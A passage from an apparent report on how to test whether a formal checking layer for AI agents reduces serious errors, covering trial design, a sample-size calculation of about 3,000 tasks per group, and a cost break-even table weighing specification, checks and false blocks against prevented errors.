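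2. Both groups have the same computing budget, and the group without the layer may spend its share on retries or longer reasoning. On school maths problems, *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) reports that a longer first attempt matched selective checking while using fewer tokens. *Is It the Agent or the Retry?* (2026) finds that few papers on image-generating agents make this kind of comparison.
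3. The score covers the whole task. As *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains, the benchmark τ²-bench counts a success only if the final database is correct and the agent also meets a list of written conditions. The scorer should not reuse the layer's own rules, because a mistake in them would then go unnoticed.
4. People who don't work on the layer review the blocked actions and count those it should have allowed.
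5. A further group uses plain validation code for the same rules, to separate the value of the rules from the value of formal methods.

The trial also has to be large, because serious errors are rare. Suppose they occur in 1% of tasks without the layer (p₁) and 0.4% with it (p₂). To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, with a 5% two-sided risk of a false alarm, each group needs n tasks:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² ≈ 3,000

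With 3,000 tasks per group, the researchers would expect about 30 serious errors without the layer and 12 with it. With 50 tasks, they would expect an average of only half an error without the layer, so seeing no errors with it would be almost no evidence that it helps. The tasks must also be largely independent. Running the same 50 tasks sixty times would provide less information than running 3,000 different tasks, because agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same ones.

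Such a trial should be affordable for a large company. Hong and colleagues paid about $80 per run of a benchmark with 50 to 300 tasks. At that price, 3,000 tasks would cost $800 to $4,800 per group, before paying anyone to write the tasks or review the blocks.

### When the savings cover the cost

Matsakis observes that people won't bother with a proof that costs more than the mistake it prevents. An illustrative calculation of a possible break-even point assumes that the layer checks each of 10,000 tasks once, reduces serious errors from 1% to 0.4% and wrongly blocks 2% of tasks. The layer would then prevent 60 errors and wrongly block 200 tasks.

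| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the specification | Paid once | $15,000 |
| Running the checks | 10,000 × $0.05 | $500 |
| Dealing with false blocks | 200 × $20 | $4,000 |
| Total cost | | $19,500 |
| Savings if an error costs $500 | 60 × $500 | $30,000 |
| Savings if an error costs $50 | 60 × $50 | $3,000 |

The company gains $10,500 if an error costs $500 and loses $16,500 if it costs $50. It breaks even at $325 per error.

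Running more tasks would lower the specification cost per task, but checks and false blocks would still cost 45 cents per task. Since the layer prevents six errors per 1,000 tasks, those two costs alone come to $75 per error prevented. If an error costs $50, the layer loses money at any volume.

In this example, false blocks cost eight times as much as the checks. If the layer wrongly blocked 10% of tasks instead of 2%, the total cost would rise to $35,500. The company would then lose $5,500 even if each error cost $500.

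The calculation also assumes that the company would otherwise do nothing. Suppose it first narrows the agent's permissions, which reduces serious errors to 0.5%. The typed layer would then prevent only 10 more errors, saving $5,000 at $500 each. It would still cost $19,500, so the company would lose $14,500.
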